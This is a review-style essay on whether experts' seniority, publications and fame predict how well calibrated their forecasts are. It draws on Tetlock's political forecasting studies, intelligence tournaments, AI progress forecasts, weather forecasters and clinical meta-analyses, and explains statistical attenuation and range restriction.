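Benjamin and colleagues also gave three of the six studies to 58 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. These trainees were 29 years old on average, compared with 47 for the experts, so the two groups compare short and long experience within the same profession.

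The experts forecast significance better than the trainees, with a mean Brier score of 0.43 against 0.51, a statistically significant difference. Both groups would have scored better by answering 50% every time. On effect size, both groups had a mean score of 0.25, but the trainees had the better median, 0.17 against 0.25. The trainees were also on the right side of 50% more often. Excluding forecasts of exactly 50%, they gave the replication less than an even chance in 68% of their forecasts, compared with 59% for the experts.

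Forecasters who were eighteen years older, with most of a research career's extra experience, were thus modestly better on one question and no better on the other. In the button-pressing study, PhD students and professors were equally accurate. Like the comparison by publication record, the cancer comparison is flawed because it favours whichever group expects more failures. To find out whether experience improves judgement about replications, researchers would need a set of studies with enough successes and failures to see whether experienced people can tell them apart.

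## Forecasting tournaments in politics and AI

Forecasting tournaments, unlike the cancer replications, have a mix of outcomes, so nobody can score well just by expecting failure. Analysts can use the results to measure calibration as well as accuracy, though many organisers publish only an overall accuracy score.

People often cite tournament results as evidence that specialists forecast their own subject better than outsiders do, and that eminent or long-serving specialists forecast it better than their less prominent colleagues. These claims need separate evidence. An organiser choosing among specialists needs evidence for the second, but most published comparisons are between specialists and outsiders.

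### Tetlock's study of political experts

The best-known test began in the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock started asking political and economic experts for forecasts. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins, in a summary of the book also titled *Expert Political judgment*, explains that for each question participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock scored calibration separately from discrimination, so the study tested whether experts' backgrounds predicted calibration itself.

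The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field. They forecast better than Berkeley undergraduates, but only slightly better than someone who gave the three outcomes equal probability. Experts with more years of experience did not forecast better, and experts did no better in their own field than outside it. Colvin (2006), in *Ditch the 'Experts'*, adds that degrees and access to classified information also made little difference.

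These null results are stronger evidence than those from Burgman and colleagues' workshops. Tetlock's 284 participants made about 290 predictions each, so their scores were much less noisy than the workshop scores, which were based on five to ten questions. With 284 people, a correlation of about 0.12 is statistically significant. If experience had been as strongly correlated with performance as peer ratings were in the pooled workshops (0.19), a study of this size would have had about a 90% chance of detecting the correlation.

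Thinking style did predict how well experts forecast. Tetlock distinguished "foxes", who combine many small pieces of knowledge and distrust grand theories, from "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. Foxes were better at both calibration and discrimination. When an outcome surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by 59% of the amount their earlier forecasts implied they should, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

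According to Colvin, fame was the only marker of status consistently related to performance, and famous experts did worse. Menand's New Yorker review, *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock as saying that experts in demand were more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues. Overconfidence is a form of poor calibration, so this suggests that prominent experts are not better at judging their own uncertainty.

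Part of the link probably comes from thinking style. Experts who tended to argue "on the one hand, on the other" were less overconfident (r = 0.37) and less famous (r = 0.28). If that tendency were the only connection between fame and overconfidence, the two would correlate very weakly, at about 0.10 (0.37 × 0.28). Tetlock thought causation ran both ways, since overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek more attention. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that a television producer will usually prefer a guest who confidently predicts a coup to one who thinks the status quo will probably continue.

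Elicitation organisers usually look for standing among colleagues, which differs from fame in the media. A scientist can have thousands of citations and never appear on television. So the result on fame is a good reason to distrust pundits, but it provides little evidence about the people whom specialists rate highly.

### How badly did the experts do?

Some readers took the study to mean that experts know nothing. The Journal of Accountancy reported that experts' forecasts were no more likely to be accurate than a tally of monkeys' dart scores. In a later paper, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues complain that reviewers often exaggerated how poorly the experts performed. They accept that experts struggled to beat people from other fields, or simple extrapolation on matters such as leader turnover, but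 deny that the forecasts were no better than a dart-throwing chimp's.

The chimp is also an odd benchmark for calibration. Someone who gives each of three outcomes a one-in-three chance is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, like the weather forecaster who says 20% every day. A knowledgeable but overconfident expert can therefore be less well calibrated than the chimp while giving much more useful forecasts. Tetlock's experts were overconfident. He said in the interview that events they were 90% sure of happened only about 70% of the time.

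Tetlock and co-workers also point out in *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) that the original study was not designed to draw out experts' best performance. This is an objection to its findings on how much specialists know compared with outsiders, but less of one to its findings on experience and degrees, because experienced and inexperienced experts worked under the same conditions.

### Specialists on nuclear weapons and borders

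The later paper reports a small test in which specialists did have an advantage. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked forecasters how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked them whether national borders would change. The last of these forecasts could first be scored in 2022.

In 1997, forecasters counted as specialists if they rated the topic as central to their work, which they were instructed to do only if they had written articles or other analyses on it. In the table, lower Brier scores, lower miscalibration and higher discrimination are better.

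| Topic | Forecasters | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.046 |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Borders | Specialists | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| Borders | Others | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.038 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists discriminated twice as well as the others, meaning they had a better idea of which countries to worry about, but the two groups were almost equally well calibrated. Calibration accounted for only about 4% of the gap in Brier scores, so an analyst who looked only at those scores could easily have wrongly concluded that the specialists were better calibrated. On borders, specialists had no advantage in discrimination or calibration.

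The nuclear result rests on very few people and events. There were 4 specialists among 13 forecasters in 1988, and 11 among 34 in 1997. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage grew when they assumed Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and disappeared on the questions they rescored as if a nuclear war had broken out. It is unsurprising that both groups were well calibrated, because most of the events were unlikely and 65% of forecasts were zero.

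### Self-rated expertise in the US intelligence tournament

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a much larger geopolitical tournament. In *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014) analysed forecasts that 2,365 people made on 166 questions between September 2011 and May 2013. The organisers recruited participants through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs, and required at least a bachelor's degree. Participants rated their own expertise on each question from 1 (not at all expert) to 5 (extremely expert). Only 2% of the ratings were a 5, and more than half were a 1 or a 2.

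The researchers compared the forecasts at each level of self-rated expertise with an estimate of the best probability the whole crowd could support. If p is a person's forecast and q is that crowd probability, their model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × ln(q / (1 − q)) + noise,

where every level of self-rated expertise has its own b. A b of 1 means that the group is neither overconfident nor underconfident on average. Suppose the crowd probability is 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1. A group with a b of 0.5 would typically give odds of only 3 to 1, or 75%, so it would be underconfident. A b above 1 would mean overconfidence.

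All five groups were underconfident, and those with higher self-ratings were less so. The estimated probability that underconfidence fell at every step from 1 to 5 was 0.87. Almost all the uncertainty concerned the two lowest groups, which the model could not separate. Satopää and colleagues suggest that people are poor at judging how little they know about an unfamiliar topic.

Self-rated expertise appears to go with better calibration in groups, but Satopää and colleagues warn against applying this result to individuals. The average of many well-calibrated forecasts is usually too cautious because each person has only some of the available information, so a group can be underconfident even when its members are not.

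A higher b could also reflect either greater knowledge or greater boldness. People who knew more about a question would have good reason to give probabilities closer to 0 or 100%, but people who were merely bolder would do so too. In a crowd that starts out underconfident, some extra boldness looks like an improvement. The analysis therefore doesn't show that people who claim to be extremely expert are better at stating uncertainty than people who claim to know a little.

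A test of political knowledge is probably more useful than a self-rating. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers 743 participants in a geopolitical tournament, who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events over two years. Cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy, as did training in probability and working in a team. People's forecasting skill was also surprisingly consistent over time. These accuracy results agree with DellaVigna and Vivalt's finding that people who forecast one study well tend to forecast others well. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters and score them on many questions, so that they don't have to rely on forecasters' backgrounds at all.

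### Senior and junior intelligence analysts

Professional analysts resemble the members of an expert panel more than tournament volunteers do. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government unit that assesses events in the Middle East and Africa. Fifteen analysts wrote the forecasts between 2005 and 2011 as part of their normal work, with a numerical probability for each. Two outside specialists judged which of the events had happened.

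The forecasts were good, with an average Brier score of 0.074. Miscalibration accounted for only 0.016 of that and came mainly from underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes calculated that the analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study. The two studies used different questions, so this doesn't show that the analysts were more skilled. Mandel and Barnes's larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found very good calibration and some underconfidence, with little sign that easy topics explained the result.

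Analysts with more than four years in the unit generally counted as senior. Mandel and Barnes measured discrimination as the chance that an event that happened had received a higher probability than one that didn't. Guessing would give 0.5. Senior analysts scored 0.951 and junior analysts 0.909, a significant difference (p = 0.025). Experience had no significant effect on calibration or the degree of underconfidence.

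This is the most favourable result for seniority in the political studies, but it concerns only discrimination. The p-value also makes the result look stronger than it is, because the test treated the 1,514 forecasts as independent when they came from only 15 people. One or two unusually good senior analysts could account for the whole difference. If the true standard errors were 15% larger than the published ones, the result would no longer be significant.

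The finding of no difference in calibration might not hold for analysts working alone. Managers reviewed every forecast and analysts normally consulted other officials, so a junior analyst's forecast of 90% partly reflected the unit's judgment.

Mandel and Barnes also showed that a manager can correct analysts' underconfidence after they have made their forecasts. When they made each forecast more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90%, the average gap between forecasts and outcomes fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because they chose the correction using the same forecasts they tested it on. A similar correction can't supply discrimination that a forecaster lacks. An organiser with enough past forecasts to estimate the correction might therefore reasonably prefer the senior analysts, even though they were no better calibrated.

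### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

For AI, the largest comparison of specialists with other forecasters comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. Some participants were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results for the 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

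Specialists answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If scores follow a normal distribution, this is roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, near the 3rd percentile.

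Specialists, chosen for their knowledge, and superforecasters, chosen for their forecasting record, both did much better than the public and about as well as each other. But individual participants did not beat two very simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". These rules were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between specialists and superforecasters.

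The specialists did better on the AI questions. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what actually happened on four questions about AI performance.

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
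| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the AI specialists and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. This supports the claim that AI specialists know more about AI than good general forecasters do. But the questions are closely related. Someone who underestimated AI progress in 2022 would have done badly on all of them, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

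The specialists' advantage may also come partly from a general expectation of rapid progress. On green technology, the same expectation made the domain experts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the domain experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the domain experts 0.60 million. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field, which would make their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast and less accurate when it is slow. Cancer researchers were similarly more optimistic about replications in their own area.

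The overall comparison measures accuracy, not calibration. The AI figures show the probabilities each group gave to a few outcomes. They don't measure calibration either, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will sometimes give a 10% chance to something that happens.

The institute's summary also compares only broad groups, without breaking down the experts by seniority, publications or reputation, so readers can't tell from it whether prominent AI researchers forecast better than their junior colleagues. The institute did check whether accuracy on short-term questions correlated with estimates of long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero and none was significant, so the scores so far give little guidance on whose estimates of catastrophe by 2100 to trust.

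### AI forecasts scored since then

The same bias appeared in other contests and panels. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and on tests such as MATH the true results fell in the far right tail of their forecast distributions. This is closer to evidence on calibration, because it shows that forecasters gave too little probability to fast progress, but it covers only a few related benchmarks.

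The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them what the best AI system would score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure within weeks of the survey closing. A reader commented below the post that this set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, which makes the score a crude measure.

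This result again gives only the direction and size of the error. The institute plans to identify which panel members were most accurate. If it publishes their scores with their career stage and publications, the panel could be the first good test of whether eminent AI researchers forecast AI better than others.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared several groups over the previous 18 months. Benjamin Todd writes about AI timelines and is a member of the institute's panel.

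| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
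| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

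The heads of the leading companies are at the top of this ranking, but that doesn't by itself show that status predicts calibration. They have information about unreleased systems that others lack, and most of their predictions were public remarks without probabilities attached. They also have a commercial interest in sounding optimistic. When progress is unexpectedly fast, the people who expect the most progress will do best, just as the pessimists did in the cancer replications. A slower period would test whether company leaders can also recognise slow progress.

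The most striking error in the table is the estimate of 2054, which came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their strong publication records did not prevent a mistake of nearly three decades. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Both men are famous, so fame would not have helped anyone decide between them.

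Todd checked five intervals, all from Todd's own forecasts. Three of the outcomes fell inside their intervals, and the other two showed much faster progress than expected. Five intervals on related questions are very little evidence about one person's calibration, let alone a group's.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports an earlier survey of AI researchers, who predicted that AI would reach many of the milestones within ten years. The survey's organisers expected the outcomes to provide evidence about how reliable individual experts were. Nearly ten years later, the comparisons that attract attention are still mostly between whole groups rather than individual experts.

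### Machine learning researchers and their own papers

One study compares machine learning researchers of different seniority. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, one of the field's leading conferences. Shortly after the submission deadline, they asked for the probability that the conference would accept each paper, and received 9,907 answers. The question included the conference's acceptance rate over the previous four years, which was about 21%.

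The authors greatly overestimated their papers' chances. Their median forecast was a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions. Forecasts of up to 35% matched the actual acceptance rates quite well. Above 35%, papers with higher forecasts were no more likely to be accepted. In more than 5% of the answers, authors gave their paper a 100% chance.

The researchers used the authors' roles at the conference as a rough measure of seniority. They ranked authors invited to be meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of other people's papers, as the most senior, followed by those invited to be ordinary reviewers and then everyone else. Meta-reviewers had an average error of 0.33 and reviewers 0.36. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), which corresponds to a 95% interval from about zero to 0.06.

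That result is fairly informative because, judging by the response rates, meta-reviewers made about 800 forecasts and reviewers about 3,200. The more senior group is unlikely to have a large advantage, though a small one is quite possible. Neither group did well. An author who had repeated the 21% in the question for every paper would have scored about 0.19.

The figures that Rastogi and colleagues call calibration errors are average Brier scores, so they also depend on discrimination and on the share of papers the conference accepted. Suppose everyone in both groups had given every paper a 70% chance of acceptance. Each accepted paper would score 0.09 and each rejected paper 0.49, so every extra percentage point of acceptances would lower a group's average by 0.004. If the conference had accepted meta-reviewers' papers at a rate 7.5 points higher than reviewers' papers, that alone would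 produce the whole difference of 0.03. The senior researchers would then have better scores only because more of their papers were accepted, even though they were no better at judging their chances. The researchers weighted the comparison for gender and region, but that would not remove this effect.

Authors who received neither invitation had larger errors than the two invited groups. Rastogi and colleagues had decided beforehand not to test that difference because the uninvited group was too mixed. It probably ranged from first-time authors to established researchers in other fields. The pattern resembles that in the reef study, where having any publication was associated with better calibration but having more was not. Reviewers also see many papers rejected, which may teach them how selective the conference is.

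The survey has other limits. Of the meta-reviewers, 21% responded, compared with 29% of reviewers and 30% of the other authors, and those who did may not be typical. Some authors may have overstated their chances in case a reviewer saw their answers, despite assurances that nobody would. People may also judge their own papers less objectively than other scientific questions, so the results may exaggerate how overconfident these researchers would be on a panel.

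A much smaller survey that Rastogi and colleagues cite found no link with seniority either. At an Australasian engineering education conference in 2010 and 2011, 60 responding authors rated their own papers, and their academic rank did not correlate with how accurately they predicted the reviews. The survey measured only accuracy, and a weak link could easily go undetected with 60 responses.

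## Why reputation may miss calibration, and where the two go together

Most studies have found little or no link between experts' standing and how well they judge uncertainty. The link may really be weak, because scientists earn their reputations in ways that have little to do with calibration. Another possibility is that reputation predicts calibration better than the published correlations suggest, but the tests were too short and the panels too small to show it.

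### What earns a reputation

Scientists become known for discoveries, long publication lists and public visibility, all of which they can achieve without ever writing down how sure they are of an unknown quantity and later checking whether they were right. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* (2015) distinguishes expertise as reliably superior performance from expertise as social standing, which people infer from credentials, seniority and confidence. An astrologer who reasons consistently and eloquently can have that standing without performing reliably better than others.

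Luck can also make reputations. When forecasters have only a few predictions on record, the one with the best record has often taken a big risk and happened to be right. Larrick and Feiler cite a 2010 study by Denrell and Fang, who found that economists whose extreme predictions came true did much worse on later predictions. This could help explain why Tetlock's most famous experts were also the most overconfident.

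Colleagues can reward good judgement only if they can see it, and in most sciences they see each other's papers but not each other's forecasts. Weather offices, however, routinely calculate a "skill score" for their forecasters, which shows how much their forecasts improve on climate records alone. Hoffman (2023), in *Identifying Experts for the Design of Human-Centered Systems*, reports that expert forecasters, whom colleagues sought out for particular problems such as hurricane tracks, had also spent more hours forecasting and performed reliably better. Skill scores measure accuracy, not calibration, and some of the agreement between reputation, experience and performance may arise because the researchers used these same kinds of evidence to identify the experts. Still, the finding suggests that reputation can follow judgement where results are visible.

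### Learning from feedback

Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus among researchers, including Shanteau (1992) and Kahneman and Klein (2009), that people develop expert judgement only when the task is predictable and they get prompt, clear feedback on many attempts. Shanteau argued that experts and novices differ little at predicting human behaviour, which has many hidden causes. Emergency doctors instead face incomplete feedback. They see how a patient responds in the first hours but often not what happens later, and the patients who come back are not a typical sample.

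Weather forecasters, by contrast, find out within a day or two whether they were right. In Murphy and Winkler's (1975) *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*, five forecasters in Denver and Milwaukee gave 50% and 75% intervals for high and low temperatures during their normal shifts. They first chose a median, then repeatedly divided the range on each side into two parts they considered equally likely.

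| | Denver | Milwaukee |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 132 | 432 |
| 50% intervals that contained the temperature | 45.5% | 53.9% |
| 75% intervals that contained the temperature | 73.5% | 79.4% |
| Average width of 75% intervals | 11.7°F | 10.1°F |
| Width of 75% intervals based on climate records | 24°F | 24°F |

The forecasters were well calibrated, and their intervals were less than half as wide as those from climate records, so their good calibration did not come from being vague.

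Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, likewise concluded that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. According to Larrick and Feiler, it rained 90% of the time when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, whereas people who are 90% sure of something are typically right about 70% of the time. They also report that Keren (1987) found experienced bridge players to be almost perfectly calibrated. Bridge players commit to winning a certain number of tricks and learn within minutes whether they have succeeded.

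Most scientists can't learn this way because they can check too few of their estimates. By a rough calculation, someone whose 80% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time needs about 30 checked estimates to have a good chance of telling overconfidence from bad luck. The Milwaukee forecasters who gave these intervals each made between 126 and 171 forecasts in ten months, so they would have had enough within three months. A researcher who finishes two studies a year would need 15 years, and would have to write down an interval before each study. Prims and Moore likewise point out that plentiful practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback reduces overconfidence, but that life rarely provides such feedback.

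Feedback is probably not the whole explanation. Murphy and Winkler asked four other forecasters in the same two offices to give probabilities for temperature intervals of a fixed width, and these forecasters were overconfident. In Denver they gave 5°F intervals an average probability of 60%, but only 46% of temperatures fell inside. In Milwaukee the figures were 47% and 40%. The four had the same kind of job and feedback as their colleagues, so skill at one way of stating uncertainty may not carry over to another. But only two or three people in each office used each format, so the difference could also come from the individuals. The Canadian intelligence analysts were well calibrated even though political events give slower and less clear feedback than the weather.

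Murphy and Winkler saw no effect of experience among nine weather forecasters. The one who seemed to do best was the youngest and had only 18 months of experience. That forecaster's 75% intervals contained 72% of the temperatures and were the narrowest. Nine people are far too few to rule out a benefit from experience, but the result is what one would expect if forecasters learn calibration in their first year or two and then stop improving. If so, seniority would be a poor guide to calibration even in a field with excellent feedback.

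### More knowledge, narrower intervals

Reputation could still predict calibration indirectly if well-regarded people know more and knowledge improves calibration. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) tested the second condition in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*. They asked 43 information technology (IT) professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, for 90% intervals on 40 questions. Half the questions were about the IT industry and half about the university, so each group had expertise in one half and not the other. This design largely removes the effect of other differences between the groups, such as age and education.

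| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals that contained the truth, questions about percentages | 44% | 41% |
| Intervals that contained the truth, questions about quantities | 43% | 36% |
| What other students expected, questions about percentages | 75% | 48% |

All the figures for actual performance are far below 90%. On percentages, the small difference between experts and novices was not statistically significant. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

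If errors follow a normal distribution, the share of intervals that contain the truth depends only on the ratio w/σ, where w is half the width of the interval and σ is the standard deviation of the error in its midpoint. A share of 90% requires a ratio of 1.64, while the experts' share of 44% implies a ratio of about 0.58, so their intervals should have been almost three times as wide. An expert who learns enough to halve σ but also halves w is just as overconfident as before.

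The experts had a modest but statistically significant advantage on quantities. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this was an exception. The true answers to the IT questions averaged more than 27 billion, and the students may have found it hard to give wide enough intervals for such large numbers.

Currency forecasters showed a similar pattern. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Önkal and co-workers in which experts made better point forecasts of exchange rates than well-informed novices. But the two groups' 90% intervals contained the actual rate about equally often, between 40% and 56% of the time.

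The IT professionals were knowledgeable but not eminent, and they didn't regularly answer such questions at work, so the experiment doesn't test reputation directly. But it weakens the main reason to expect reputation to predict calibration, which is that reputation reflects knowledge. The 136 students who guessed how others had performed rightly expected experts to give narrower and better-centred intervals, but they also mistakenly expected experts to be much better calibrated. The social expectation hypothesis therefore seems to describe beliefs about calibration as well as accuracy.

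### How noisy scores hide a link

All of this suggests that the link really is weak, but the tests themselves also make any link look weaker than it is. Random error in either of two measures pulls the correlation between them towards zero, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. Its size depends on reliability, the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people rather than chance:

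observed r = true r × √(reliability of status measure × reliability of calibration score).

Unreliable measures can make a moderate link between status and calibration look weak. If the true correlation is 0.4, and the reliability is 0.8 for the status measure and 0.4 for the calibration score, the observed correlation would be 0.4 × √(0.8 × 0.4), or about 0.23.

A reliability of 0.4 is realistic for a short test. Among DellaVigna and Pope's academics, errors on any two questions correlated at about 0.09, which gives a seven-question test a reliability of 0.41 by the Spearman–Brown formula. That figure is for accuracy, but the reef study allows a rough estimate for calibration. With 13 questions, chance alone would give the women's hit rates a standard deviation of about 0.11. The actual standard deviation, inferred from the published figures, was about 0.17, so the reliability was around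 0.6.

Adding seed questions helps less when they are related. Calleo shows that if the outcomes of every pair of questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, given what the expert knows, even an unlimited number of them provides less information than 15 unrelated ones.

A rating averaged over a dozen or more colleagues is probably much more reliable than a short test, so 0.8 may be too low for peer ratings. Self-ratings are less reliable. *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise* (Baltes and Diehl, 2018) found that programmers' ratings of their own expertise depended on the context.

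An organiser has only the noisy peer ratings to go on, so the pooled workshop correlation of −0.19 between ratings and error should be corrected only for noise in the test. If the test's reliability is 0.4, the correlation would become −0.19/√0.4, or −0.30. Correcting for noise in the ratings as well, with a reliability of 0.8, would give −0.34. At −0.30, the higher-rated of two random participants would be the more accurate one about 60% of the time, rather than 56%. The correction doesn't strengthen the evidence for a link, because it widens the interval around the estimate by the same factor, and the interval still includes zero.

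Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann made similar corrections when they reanalysed research on human judgement. They found that allowing for measurement problems raised the estimates of how well people judge and reduced the apparent disagreement between studies.

### Comparing eminent people with each other

Correlations also shrink when everyone in a study has similar status. This is known as range restriction. If r is the correlation in the whole field and u is the spread of status in the panel divided by its spread in the field, the correlation in the panel is

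r(panel) = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²).

With r = 0.4 and u = 0.5, the correlation is 0.2/√0.88, or about 0.21, so halving the spread of status roughly halves the correlation. This is because the differences in calibration that go with status shrink by half, while other differences in calibration stay the same.

Panels of eminent people are especially prone to this because organisers have already used reputation to select them. The experts in the citation study, for example, were all internationally known. Larrick and Feiler describe a similar case in American football. Any professional team's scouts can predict college players' success better than novices could, but no team is consistently better at it than the others, because they all invest heavily in scouting.

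The formula assumes that calibration improves steadily with status. There were hints in the reef study that people who had published something were better calibrated than people who had not, but that publishing more was not linked to better calibration. If that is right, the correlation among published scientists would be close to zero rather than half as large.

Range restriction and noise together can make a link almost impossible to detect. If the panel's correlation is 0.21 and the reliabilities are still 0.4 and 0.8, the observed correlation will be about 0.12. A study would need roughly 540 experts to have an 80% chance of detecting it, about as many as took part in all 49 panels that Cooke and colleagues analysed combined.

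A weak correlation among eminent people is still the relevant one for an organiser choosing among them. With a correlation of 0.21, the more prominent of two candidates on a shortlist would be the better calibrated one about 57% of the time. A correlation of 0.4 raises that to 63%, but this figure applies to two people drawn at random from the whole field, so it matters only for deciding whether to widen the search to people with much less standing. Studies of eminent panels provide little evidence about that decision, so they don't justify ignoring qualifications altogether.

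### Do these problems explain the weak results?

If noise and range restriction were hiding a strong link, it should appear in studies with long tests and a wide range of people. It did not appear in Tetlock's study, where each expert took a very long test, or in DellaVigna and Pope's, where status varied widely. Correcting for noise in DellaVigna and Pope's test, which had a reliability of about 0.6, would increase the correlation between citations and error from 0.16 to about 0.21, so more-cited experts would still tend to make larger errors.

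Several other traits showed clear links with calibration despite the noise. The reef study used only 13 questions and still found a large difference in calibration between men and women, and Tetlock found that foxes were better calibrated than hedgehogs. A link with seniority or publications as strong as these would probably have shown up too.

So the link between reputation and calibration is probably weak in most fields, though somewhat stronger than the raw correlations suggest. But in the citation study's small panels, noise and range restriction could easily have hidden a moderate link.

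### Where experience helps

Clinical psychology has the largest body of evidence on experience, though it concerns accuracy rather than calibration. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined studies from 1970 to 1996 in which 4,607 clinicians made judgements such as diagnoses and prognoses. More experienced clinicians were slightly more accurate (d = 0.12), whereas earlier researchers had generally concluded that accuracy does not improve with training or experience. With an effect of this size, a more experienced clinician would be more accurate than a less experienced one about 53% of the time. A follow-up covering 6,685 clinicians in research from 1997 to 2010 gave a similar effect of 0.16, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.26.

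The link in these results is real but tiny, and many separate studies had missed it. Range restriction may be part of the reason, since most of the studies compared people who all had some clinical training. One of the largest effects in the first meta-analysis, 1.71, came from a study that compared people with no clinical experience to people with a lot. With a difference of that size, an experienced person would be more accurate than an inexperienced one almost 90% of the time.

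Other medical research suggests that the first years matter most. In a study summarized by the US health research agency AHRQ, emergency physicians with more than 18 months of experience were less likely to make errors, while their age made no difference. *Systematic review: the relationship between clinical experience and quality of health care* found only one study in which doctors with more years in practice did better on every outcome, and concluded that those who have practised longest may be at risk of providing worse care. One possible reason is that some still follow what they learned in training after the recommended treatment has changed.

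Clinicians' confidence predicts their accuracy only slightly better than their experience does. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy (95% interval 0.06 to 0.24). This is closer to a test of calibration than comparing experience with accuracy, because well-calibrated clinicians would be right more often when they felt surer.

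Auditors are one of the few professional groups outside weather forecasting and games whose intervals were close to well calibrated. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 1982 study in which Tomassini and co-workers asked auditors to estimate account balances. Their 98% intervals contained the true balance 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% intervals were, if anything, too wide. But the researchers had trained the auditors in stating probabilities and let them revise their answers after consultation. The study also had no comparison group of novices, so the training may explain the result as much as the auditors' experience does.

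## Choosing experts for AI risk panels and researcher surveys

Nobody can yet check most estimates of AI risk, so governments, companies and journalists rely on surveys and panels of people who seem qualified to make such estimates. Organisers choose these people mainly by their publications, citations and position, as in other fields, and rarely test their calibration.

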